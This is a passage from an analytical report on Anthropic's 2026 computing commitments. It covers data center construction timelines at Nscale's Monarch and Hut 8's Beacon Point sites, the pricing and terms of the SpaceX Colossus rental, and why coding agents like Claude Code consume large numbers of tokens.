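| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
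| $900.9 billion | Amended filing, November 10 | The same, updated |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, left the total commitments blank, so readers had to add up separate figures. As of June 30, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases, in addition to the $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. New and amended contracts after that date added about $245 billion. The sum is $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the true total was probably lower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a consistent estimate of roughly $800 billion.

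Parekh's $530 billion figure, which came from the technology news site The Information, covers only leases. It is plausible if most of the $245 billion added after June was also for leases. Forlini's total is harder to defend because it includes an estimate that Anthropic did not treat as an obligation and seems to leave out much of what Anthropic signed in the summer and autumn.

Forlini also wrote that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal "with various providers" on December 31, 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake. On that day, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. Together they come to at most $105 billion, about a quarter of $417 billion. Forlini also describes contracts that start in different years and last from one to 20 years, which does not sound like a single deal.

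Anthropic's financial year ends on December 31. Companies often list important contracts signed after the year's end in a note to their accounts, and the $417 billion may have come from such a note. That figure roughly fits the growth in purchase commitments and unstarted leases, which was about $482 billion in the first half of 2026, before allowing for overlap. If so, the $417 billion covers many contracts, all of which Anthropic signed over several months of 2026.

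The November totals are the best ones to use because Anthropic calculated them itself. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, of which the company expected to incur about half ($451.6 billion) by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### What Anthropic had ordered in time for September

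If computing takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, most of what Anthropic could use in September 2026 came from orders it placed between March and September 2025. The exception was computing that a supplier already had running, such as SpaceX's. Anthropic was much smaller in 2025, with third-quarter revenue of $1.4 billion, compared with $17.0 billion a year later. Its commitments at the end of 2025 were at most about an eighth of what they were in November 2026.

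Anthropic had also been deliberately cautious. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company planned its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which meant it expected demand to exceed its plans about nine times out of ten. He wanted to be sure that Anthropic could pay its bills if demand fell short. Anthropic later told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past and had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

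## Why does signed capacity take a year or more to reach users?

When Anthropic signs for a new data center, the supplier usually still has to raise most of the money, put up the building and install the chips. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reports that building a data center on site takes 24 to 36 months. Anthropic often waits less, 12 to 18 months, because it signs after the developer has found land and arranged for electricity.

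### The steps from contract to first user

The table shows roughly how long each step takes for a large American site. The times for permits, power and the building are based on projects described below. The rest are general estimates, because companies seldom publish how long those steps take.

| Step | Rough time | Usual cause of delay | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | several months | lenders want a signed customer | permits, groundwork |
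| Permits | about six months for a gas plant in West Virginia | incomplete applications, appeals | financing, groundwork |
| Power | about a year for small gas engines, several years for large equipment | waiting lists | the building |
| Building and cooling | one to two years | late equipment, shortage of workers | power, chip orders |
| Chips | six months to a year from the order | a new generation ships late | the building |
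| Networking and testing | weeks to a few months | faulty parts | building the next hall |
| Adapting the model software | weeks to a few months | unfamiliar chips | most of the steps above |

Done one after another, these steps could easily take four years. Builders save time by overlapping them, both across the site and within each building. For example, according to Microsoft's *Conover* page, a public log of one of its construction projects, crews had finished the foundations and floor slabs of several buildings by May 2026 and were starting to put up steel. By the time of a later update, some crews were fitting out the interiors and installing mechanical and electrical equipment while others began work on new parts of the site.

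The chips go in near the end because they need working power and cooling. Nvidia's newest systems pack 72 GPUs into one rack and cool them with liquid, so the pipes have to work before anyone can switch on a rack. Technicians then cable the racks together and run everything at full load to find faulty parts, because a large model runs across many chips at once and one bad cable can hold up all of them.

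Anthropic's engineers also have to adapt the model software to new chips. Code that runs quickly on one generation of chips may run slowly on the next until engineers rewrite the parts that do the most arithmetic. They can start on early samples of the chips during construction, so this work should rarely delay a site's opening.

The opening date usually depends on whichever comes last: the electricity, the building or the chips. A shortage of money can delay all three.

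### Why developers want a signed customer first

The Information reported in March 2026 that setting up one gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs more than $50 billion. At that price, the 460 MW that Anthropic ordered from Nscale would cost at least $23 billion. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). It can't pay for the project from its earnings, so it has to borrow or sell shares.

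Before financing a data center, a lender wants to know who will pay the rent. Anthropic's payments, at about $7.4 billion a year, would cover $23 billion of construction and equipment in a little over three years, before interest and running costs. Without a customer, the lender would have only a half-built data center and chips that lose value every year.

Nscale has used this approach elsewhere. *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*, a note from the research firm Sacra, argues that having OpenAI as the first customer made a Norwegian site easier to finance. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* describes Nscale as securing large customers before it builds.

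A signed agreement secures capacity only if it is binding. In March 2026, Microsoft signed a letter of intent to rent the whole first phase of the Monarch campus, the West Virginia site where Anthropic's chips will go. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, by measuredai, points out that the letter was non-binding. Microsoft pulled out that summer after reviewing its data center plans, and Google also turned the capacity down, according to a Semafor report relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese news digest. Anthropic then took some of that capacity.

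Aker, a Norwegian investment company that owns part of Nscale, confirmed in a regulatory notice that Nscale had won a contract worth roughly $45 billion, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. The notice didn't name the customer, but it is firmer evidence of the deal than the unnamed sources in the first news reports.

Developers do the cheaper work before they have a customer and most of the expensive work afterwards. At Monarch, an earlier owner, Fidelis New Energy, spent about three years preparing the site before Nscale bought it. *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by the project-tracking company Cleanview, dates the plan to August 2023, when Fidelis announced a hydrogen-powered data center. If the first chips are running at the end of 2027, the project will have taken more than four years, but Anthropic will have waited only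 16 months.

A gap between signing and delivery is normal in this business. A supplier could shorten it by building before it has a customer, but it would have to find billions of dollars for a site that might stay empty, and few lenders would share that risk.

### Power and permits at Monarch

Monarch will generate its own electricity from natural gas and won't connect to the public grid. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but Nscale has to build a power plant as well as a data center. The standard equipment for a plant of this size has a waiting list of several years, according to The Information, so Nscale chose many small engines.

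*3 buildings, nearly 1,000 natural gas, diesel engines* (Ross, 2026) describes the design in the permit application. The first phase has 864 gas engines of 2.5 MW each, or 2,160 MW in total, with 288 engines for each of the three H-shaped data center buildings. Another 120 engines are for emergencies and other jobs.

Nscale plans 1.38 GW of computing in this phase, according to its page about the campus. Split evenly among three buildings, that is 460 MW each, exactly what Anthropic ordered, so Anthropic is probably renting the equivalent of one building. Stanciuc reports that the chips will start coming online in the first building. Each building would have 720 MW of engines for its 460 MW of computing. The difference presumably goes to cooling and to spare engines, which an off-grid site needs in case one breaks down.

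The previous owner ordered the engines in January 2026, seven months before Anthropic signed. According to Cleanview, they are due between September 2026 and August 2027. If they arrive at an even pace, the first building's share would be there by about the end of 2026, so the engines shouldn't delay the building. The gas supply is less certain. A utility, Hope Gas, plans a 30-mile pipeline to the site, and the state was still reviewing permits for gas pipes in June, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

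Nscale's subsidiary applied for the construction permit on April 20, 2026. The state first checks that an application is complete. An environmental campaigner told Ross that the state then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit, and that the public has 30 days to comment.

The permit for Adams Fork, another off-grid power plant for a data center, took just over six months. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2025) received the application on March 26, 2025, and a revised version in May. It declared the application complete on June 4, ten weeks after the first submission, and issued *Permit R13-3715* (2025) on October 2, exactly 120 days later. At the same pace, Monarch would have had its permit in late October 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic cut the Claude Code limits.

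A project can still face challenges after it receives a permit. Opponents appealed the August 2025 permit for Ridgeline, another planned gas-powered data center complex in West Virginia. A year later, *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) reported that regulators had only just cleared a challenge over control of the site.

Monarch has opponents too. Neighbors have complained about dust, and in July 2026 the state found that stormwater had overwhelmed the site's drainage and erosion controls and contributed to flooding nearby, according to *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding* (Schulz, 2026). But Nscale is building in one of the easier states for permits, where a 2025 law puts very large data centers under state control and leaves local governments little power to block them.

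### Buildings, chips and money at Monarch

Site preparation began in April 2026. On September 20, six days after the cut, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) quoted Nscale's site manager as saying that crews were still doing groundwork and "nearing the point" of putting up the buildings. Two months later, West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) still described the site as under construction.

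To have the first chips running by the end of 2027, Nscale has about 15 months from the start of vertical construction, or about 20 from the first groundwork. That is possible, but faster than the 24 to 36 months Computer Weekly gives, and Nscale must also build the power plant in that time.

Nscale and its staff have given several opening dates, and some of the differences come from what they were counting.

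| When | Expected date | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | first half of 2028 | 2 GW of power |
| April 2026 | early 2027 | first phase in operation |
| Earlier version of Nscale's web page | early 2028 | 1.35 GW of computing |
| August 2026 | end of 2027 | start of operations |

The March date comes from a press release carried by AAP. The optimistic April date comes from Nscale's power chief, Dan Shapiro, in an interview with Ross (2026) for *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*. Early 2027 was no longer realistic by late September, because the buildings had not yet gone up. The other three dates are compatible if the first building opens at the end of 2027 and the others follow in the first half of 2028.

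The West Virginia campus will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so its schedule also depends on deliveries that the builders can't control. If Nvidia ships the chips late or supplies bigger customers first, Nscale may finish the building before it has chips to install. Nscale could ask Anthropic to accept older chips, but those do less work with the same electricity, and the building may need changes to hold a different type of rack. Nvidia does own part of Nscale, which gives it a reason to help the project succeed.

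Money looks like the bigger problem. Nscale's web page now lists a planned investment of more than $69 billion, up from more than $20 billion in an earlier version for almost the same amount of computing. The higher figure works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which matches The Information's estimate for a full set of Nvidia servers, so the lower figure probably left out most of the chips.

Nscale disclosed in the prospectus it filed for its listing on September 18, 2026, that nobody had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements. Deutscher lists what the company had raised or hoped to raise: more than $4.6 billion of debt since the start of the year, $3.1 billion of notes that can turn into shares, and up to $3 billion from the listing. The total is about $10.7 billion, less than half the cost of Anthropic's share of Monarch.

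Nscale can't spend all of it there, either. It plans to put about $3 billion into sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina. Lenders also often tie a loan to one purpose. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* notes that one of Nscale's loans pays for hardware and another for a project in Narvik, Norway.

Nscale has enough money to do groundwork but not to buy chips for 460 MW. Financing is the step at Monarch most likely to push the date past the end of 2027.

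### How much of Nscale's capacity was running

In the same prospectus, Nscale reported $103.4 billion of "active and contracted" business as of August 31, 2026. Only $2.6 billion of that, or 2.5%, was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Nscale had installed 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs it listed as active and contracted, or about 5%. It had five data centers running, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and shared four of those buildings with other organizations.

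Nscale's contract backlog can grow very quickly because a contract counts in full on the day the customer signs it, which may be years before a chip runs, as *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) explains. The backlog was $51 billion in early August 2026 and had doubled four weeks later, mostly because of Anthropic, while the Monarch site was still only earthworks. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* makes the same point about revenue that depends on unfinished buildings.

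Nscale's sales are also far behind forecast. In March, documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for investors projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. Nscale took in less than a tenth of the 2026 figure in the first six months of the year. Sales might rise steeply late in the year as new sites open, but to reach the forecast, Nscale would need nearly ten times as much revenue in the second half as in the first.

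Nscale is an extreme case because it is young. But CoreWeave, an established company and the largest publicly traded specialist cloud provider, was running only a little over 1 GW of its 3.5 GW of contracted power in early 2026, or less than a third, according to Claw Times, a minor news site. CoreWeave expected to turn 36% of its contracted business into revenue within two years and 75% within four.

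### The Texas site was further along

The data center for Anthropic's other August deal is at Beacon Point, Hut 8's campus in Nueces County. Hut 8 (2026) announced the first 352 MW in May 2026, three months before the Lambda deal became public. By then it had a tenant, an electricity supplier (American Electric Power) and an engineering firm to manage construction (Jacobs). In *Cases & Deals*, King & Spalding, Hut 8's law firm, says the Jacobs agreement is worth several billion dollars and calls Hut 8's method "power-first", meaning that it secures electricity before anything else.

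Hut 8 later leased another 352 MW to the same tenant. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease* reports that the campus has an agreement for 1,000 MW from the Texas grid. Both phases were under construction, and the first power was on schedule for early 2027, according to The Tech Capital's *Hut 8 signs second fifteen year lease at 1GW Beacon Point campus*.

| | Monarch, West Virginia | Beacon Point, Texas |
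|---|---|---|
| Source of power | 864 gas engines on site | public grid, 1,000 MW agreement |
| First power | engine deliveries from September 2026 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Buildings in autumn 2026 | about to start | under construction |
| First data halls | end of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 (phase 1), second quarter of 2028 (phase 2) |
| Main uncertainty | financing | the contracts between the companies |

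Based on the first-phase date in The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*, Hut 8 expects to take 14 to 17 months from signing its tenant to handing over the first hall. The two phases are the same size, so Anthropic's share of about 350 MW could be either. Each hall will have power and cooling but no chips, which Lambda must then install and test. Claude users might therefore benefit in late 2027 if Anthropic has the first phase, or in the second half of 2028 if it has the second.

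Hut 8 leases the building to Nvidia, not to Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal*. This may explain how Lambda could miss its November lease deadline while Hut 8's construction continued. If Lambda dropped out, Nvidia would still have the lease on the Texas building and could offer the space to someone else.

Most of the money for a data center goes on what is inside the building, so a developer can get the slower work well under way before anyone pays for chips. Each of Hut 8's 352 MW leases is worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, or about $650 million a year. Anthropic would pay Lambda an average of $5.8 billion a year, nearly nine times as much, for about the same number of megawatts. The comparison isn't exact, because Hut 8's tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent.

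### How late do data centers run?

There is no good average for delays, and late projects get more attention than punctual ones. Nscale postponed the opening of its site in Loughton, in Essex, England, from the last quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to an article in The Times quoted by Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia. The Times called Loughton Nscale's first data center of its own. A delay of one quarter is unremarkable, but Monarch is a far bigger project, and Nscale has little experience.

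Satellite images can be used to check construction progress without relying on developers' announcements. For its *Satellite Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, looks for finished roofs and signs of working cooling equipment. On June 22, 2026, it found extensive earthworks and the beginnings of the main buildings at Stargate New Mexico, a site for OpenAI. Work had advanced a great deal since February, but Epoch AI estimated that the site had no usable computing capacity and projected completion in 2028.

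That site was not late, and it shows that a large data center can need months of visible work before it serves any users, then add a lot of computing in a short time. Anthropic's supply will probably grow in similar jumps, which makes it hard to plan a weekly limit more than a few months ahead.

### How some data centers open sooner

The fastest data center projects start with an existing building. xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It moved into an empty factory instead of constructing a building, and used gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the utility to supply all the power. Nvidia said at the time that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which is about as fast as installation and testing have ever gone at this scale.

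Old bitcoin mines offer another shortcut because they already have large power connections, so their owners don't have to wait for electricity. Sacra's *Securing 1.2 GW Power Capacity* reports that Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, had 1.2 GW of contracted power in 2024 and said it could convert enough of its sites to deliver nearly 500 MW for AI. The buildings still need better cooling and networks. Factory-made modules can also cut construction from years to months, according to Computer Weekly, if the site has power to run them.

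Monarch's small engines apply the same idea, but the campus needs so many that it still has to build one of the larger gas plants in the country. Even xAI's pace would have been too slow to help Claude Code users in September. If Nscale had started the day its deal made the news and finished in 122 days, as xAI did, the chips would have come online around December 26.

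## What capacity could Anthropic get at once, and at what price?

Anthropic can avoid the wait for construction by renting chips that another company already runs. In May 2026 it rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, and it had most of the chips within about two months. These chips cost roughly one and a half to two times as much per megawatt as those in the August deals.

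### How soon the SpaceX chips were in use

Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would have access to Colossus 1 "within the month", and SpaceX's payment terms suggest that this was about right. Anthropic's rate was lower for May and June, while SpaceX was still adding capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A supplier can rarely charge full price before delivery, so most of the chips were probably available by July.

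By June the deal also covered part of Colossus II, SpaceX's newer site. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add chips there throughout the month. The SpaceX capacity would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

A working data center of this size is rarely available to rent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company could lease out Colossus 1 because it had already moved its own training to Colossus II, as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had run into delays in sending data and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

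Both explanations may be true, and the faults would matter less to Anthropic. When a company trains one model across several sites, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection or an older chip delays all the others. For inference, a fairly small group of chips can answer a user on its own, so Anthropic could use Colossus 1 as many small, separate systems.

### How the SpaceX contract grew

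The contract nearly tripled in value within five months.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Most Anthropic would pay | Monthly payment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | not disclosed | not disclosed | over 300 MW, over 220,000 GPUs |
| May 20 to June 12 | about $45 billion | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 GPUs |
| September 30 | $84.5 billion | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| October 26 | $120.5 billion | about $3.1 billion from December | not disclosed |

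The September figure comes from filing documents seen by Reuters and reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic still expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

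Anthropic is committed to paying only a small part of the $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the June terms allowed either side to give 90 days' notice only after the first three months. The guaranteed term was therefore about six months, which matches Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease. Under the October terms, the first of two agreements can end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. From December on, Anthropic must pay between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the monthly bill is split between the two agreements.

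### Did Anthropic tie higher limits to this capacity?

Anthropic said in its May 6 post that the SpaceX partnership and its other recent deals meant that "we've been able to increase our usage limits", and that the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers. At Anthropic's developer conference that day, Amodei said the SpaceX deal was intended to raise those subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

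Besides doubling the five-hour limit, Anthropic raised the limits for developers who pay by the token for its Opus models. It also stopped lowering Claude Code's limits at peak hours for Pro and Max accounts. That practice had probably contributed to the recent complaints that Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) mentions.

The peak-hours rule is good evidence that Anthropic was short of chips in the spring. A company that rents chips by the month pays the same for them at all hours, so if Anthropic had only wanted to spend less on heavy users, it would have had little reason to restrict them more at busy times.

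| | May 2026 | Late August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New deals | SpaceX | Nscale and Lambda |
| State of the site | chips already running | groundwork in West Virginia, construction in Texas |
| Time until users could benefit | weeks | a year or more |
| What Anthropic said about its limits | new capacity allowed an increase | it had evaluated what it could sustainably provide |
| Change | five-hour limit doubled | weekly Claude Code limit cut by 17% |

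The comparison shows that a computing deal can help users within weeks if the chips already exist. It is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic made the September cut, because the two changes involved different limits and Anthropic never publicly credited any particular deal for the weekly promotion. Anthropic also raised the five-hour limit on the day it announced the SpaceX deal, before it had access to most of the chips, so it must have been relying on chips it already had or on SpaceX delivering soon.

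Anthropic was probably bringing more computing capacity into use in the same quarter that it cut the weekly limit. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX received about $5.03 billion in the third quarter from one large customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is about $1.68 billion a month, a third more than the June contract required. Unless SpaceX had raised its price per chip, Anthropic was renting more chips than in June. If a shortage caused the cut, demand must have grown faster than the supply of rented chips.

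### The price of speed

SpaceX charged $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs under the June terms, or roughly $5.27 per chip per hour. Neither company has said how much power the chips at Colossus II use, so comparing this deal with the August deals requires an estimate of their power use. The table's low estimate of the SpaceX deal's size assumes those chips draw as much power as the ones at Colossus 1, and the high estimate assumes twice as much.

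| | SpaceX, June terms | Nscale and Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | $15.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Size | about 440 to 590 MW (estimated) | about 810 MW |
| Price per megawatt per year | $26 million to $34 million | $16.5 million |
| First use | May 2026 | second half of 2027 or later |
| Guaranteed term | about six months | six years |

The gap is probably wider per token. Many of the chips at Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, two generations older than the Vera Rubin chips that Nscale plans to install, and they do less work with the same electricity.

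Anthropic paid for the right to leave as well as for speed. By contrast, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Those three contracts can't be used to compare prices, because their totals are minimum payments and Anthropic may well spend more.

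Anthropic's accounts show that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It didn't name the suppliers, but SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer, so SpaceX probably supplied most of the capacity.

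Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company attributed the loss mainly to the short-term computing, but also to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. At the price of the August deals, the same amount of computing might have cost $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion less, which would also have turned the loss into a profit.

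The adjusted operating margin is a better measure of the cost because it leaves out the donation charges and stock-based pay. It fell from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic attributed the fall primarily to short-term computing. On quarterly revenue of $17 billion, a four-point drop is nearly $700 million.

Until then, Anthropic's computing costs had been falling relative to its revenue. In the first half of 2025 the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner, and a year later it spent 55% of its revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 the cost had fallen to 48% of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that it rose to 58% in the third quarter.

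The extra computing may still have been worth buying. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's computing costs rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion. But those figures cover all its customers. If Anthropic had rented chips at these prices to keep flat-plan subscribers at 150, it would have earned little extra revenue, except from subscribers who would otherwise have canceled.

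Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could have afforded to rent enough chips to keep the higher limit. If it didn't rent them, either it couldn't find them or it didn't think serving flat-price subscribers was worth the cost.

### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Anthropic can rent from more suppliers than most AI companies because it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Any AI chip can do the calculations needed to run a model, but the types differ in how much memory they have, how they connect to one another and how they round numbers. Each type therefore needs its own version of the software, which takes a lot of engineering.

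Anthropic's engineers must also check that Claude gives equally good answers on every type of chip. Small differences in rounding can change which word the model picks next. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips had sometimes excluded the most likely next word, giving some users worse answers.

Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to chips across its suppliers. It told investors that this took "years of significant investment", as quoted by Forlini. If one supplier has spare chips, Anthropic can move suitable work there and free up chips elsewhere. Colossus 1 was fairly easy to add because Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs. A large block of unfamiliar chips would have taken longer to put to use, even if they were idle.

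### Renting from a rival

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, competes with Anthropic. According to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison, it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents chips. Earlier in 2026, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". He changed his mind after meeting the team, but Anthropic now depends on his company for a large part of its computing.

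SpaceX can also give the 90-day notice. Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the chips to someone else, given the shortage, or use them for its own models. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two and a half to four months' rent at the June rate. Anthropic rents much more from SpaceX now, so the cost may well have risen.

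The notice period could have influenced the September limit. Under the June terms, SpaceX could give notice from about August, so when Anthropic announced its new permanent limit on August 29, it may have been certain of the SpaceX chips only until late November. That would have made a permanent limit of 150 risky. This is speculative because the two companies amended their agreements several times between May and October and have not published the dates, so they may already have agreed on a longer term by August 29.

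The October terms give Anthropic more time, but probably not enough to replace SpaceX's chips with those from the August deals. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose some of that capacity by early April 2027, several months before the first data hall in Texas is due to open. Other capacity may come sooner. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* mentions a July 2026 agreement with AMD for up to 2 GW, with the first half due between January and June 2027.

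SpaceX has good reasons to keep Anthropic as a tenant. Anthropic supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, if Bloomberg is right, and Parekh credits the AI business for SpaceX's first profit as a public company. If Anthropic left, Musk would have to find another customer able to pay $3.1 billion a month, or enough work for the chips at his own company.

### How many idle clusters are left?

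Colossus 1 was available because one company changed its plans, and few others have hundreds of thousands of recent chips to spare. Anthropic also has to compete for the available capacity. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a much smaller AI company, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing through 2029.

By the autumn, SpaceX had to build more capacity for Anthropic. Musk said in November that Anthropic could want another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is more than 30 times the original Colossus 1 deal. SpaceX has no idle data centers on that scale, so Anthropic would have to wait for construction there too.

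## Why do coding agents use so much computing capacity?

A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Over a task of 100 steps, the model can read nearly 12 million tokens, even though the conversation is only 218,000 tokens long at the end. A short chat may take fewer than 14,000. Anthropic can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the results of earlier steps, but those results take up memory. People have also been giving agents longer tasks and running more agents at once.

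### One small task, step by step

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes a user asking Claude Code to fix a failing test. Claude Code first sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any notes about the project and the user's message. These don't include the test's code, so the model replies with a tool call, a short instruction to open the test file. Claude Code opens the file on the user's computer, adds the text to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

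The model then issues a command to read the code that the test checks, so the next request contains the instructions, the message and both files. It then makes an edit and runs the test, and each action leads to another full request. The fifth request includes the passing test result, and the model responds with a short summary. Each of the five requests for this small fix contains the entire conversation so far.

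Claude Code has to resend the whole conversation with each request because the model retains nothing between requests. A file that the agent opened in the morning still adds to the computing required in the afternoon, even if it turned out to be irrelevant. Anthropic gives the example of a test program that prints a line for each of 400 passing tests, all of which stay in the conversation for the rest of the session.

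Most of these requests happen without the user doing anything. For *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) collected Claude Code sessions from researchers in their lab. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many requests as users did.

### Reading and writing strain different parts of the chip

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes its input. It can work on many tokens at once, so this phase mainly strains the chip's arithmetic units.

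During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model. In each run, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so speed usually depends on how fast memory delivers data. Anthropic charges about five times as much per token for output as for input because writing a token keeps the chip busy for longer than reading one.

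Providers make decode cheaper by answering many users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters serves all of them. But the chips must also hold each user's conversation in memory, so when conversations are long, fewer fit and each fetch serves fewer users.

Coding agents read far more than they write. Tiwari and colleagues found that the ratio of input to output was about 21 times higher for coding agents than for chat, if the server reused nothing from earlier requests.

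### How the tokens add up

Suppose a session starts with c tokens of context and each step adds d tokens. After n steps, the model has read this many tokens in total:

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The model reads the starting context of c tokens at each of n steps, for a total of nc tokens. It also reads d added tokens at step 2, 2d at step 3 and so on, up to (n − 1)d at the last step, which adds dn(n − 1)/2 tokens to the total.

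With 20,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 added per step, the total grows like this:

| Step | Tokens read at this step | Tokens read so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 3.45 million |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million |
| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million |

If the context starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 each turn, the model processes 13,500 tokens across a short chat of six turns. The 100-step task requires it to process nearly 900 times as many.

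Experiments give ratios of the same order of magnitude. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each attempt 500 real software problems four times. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. If each step adds a similar amount of input, doubling the number of steps in a long session nearly quadruples the total input. That growth is quadratic, though Bai and colleagues call it exponential.

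When a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and the context starts growing again from a much smaller size.

The numbers in the example are realistic for a long session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) analyzed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for their daily work. In steps where the context grew, the average increase was about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. The average session read 12.9 million tokens, but a minority of long sessions raised that average. The median session had only about 16 steps and, by the formula, would read 560,000 tokens.

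*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares the TraceLab sessions with other records of AI use. The TraceLab data had 83 requests per session and 154,000 tokens per request, while a large record of chats had four requests per session and about 1,000 tokens per request. Another set of real coding-agent traffic was much lighter than TraceLab's, with fewer than two requests per session and 5,700 tokens per request, but it covers only two hours, so it probably cuts many sessions short.

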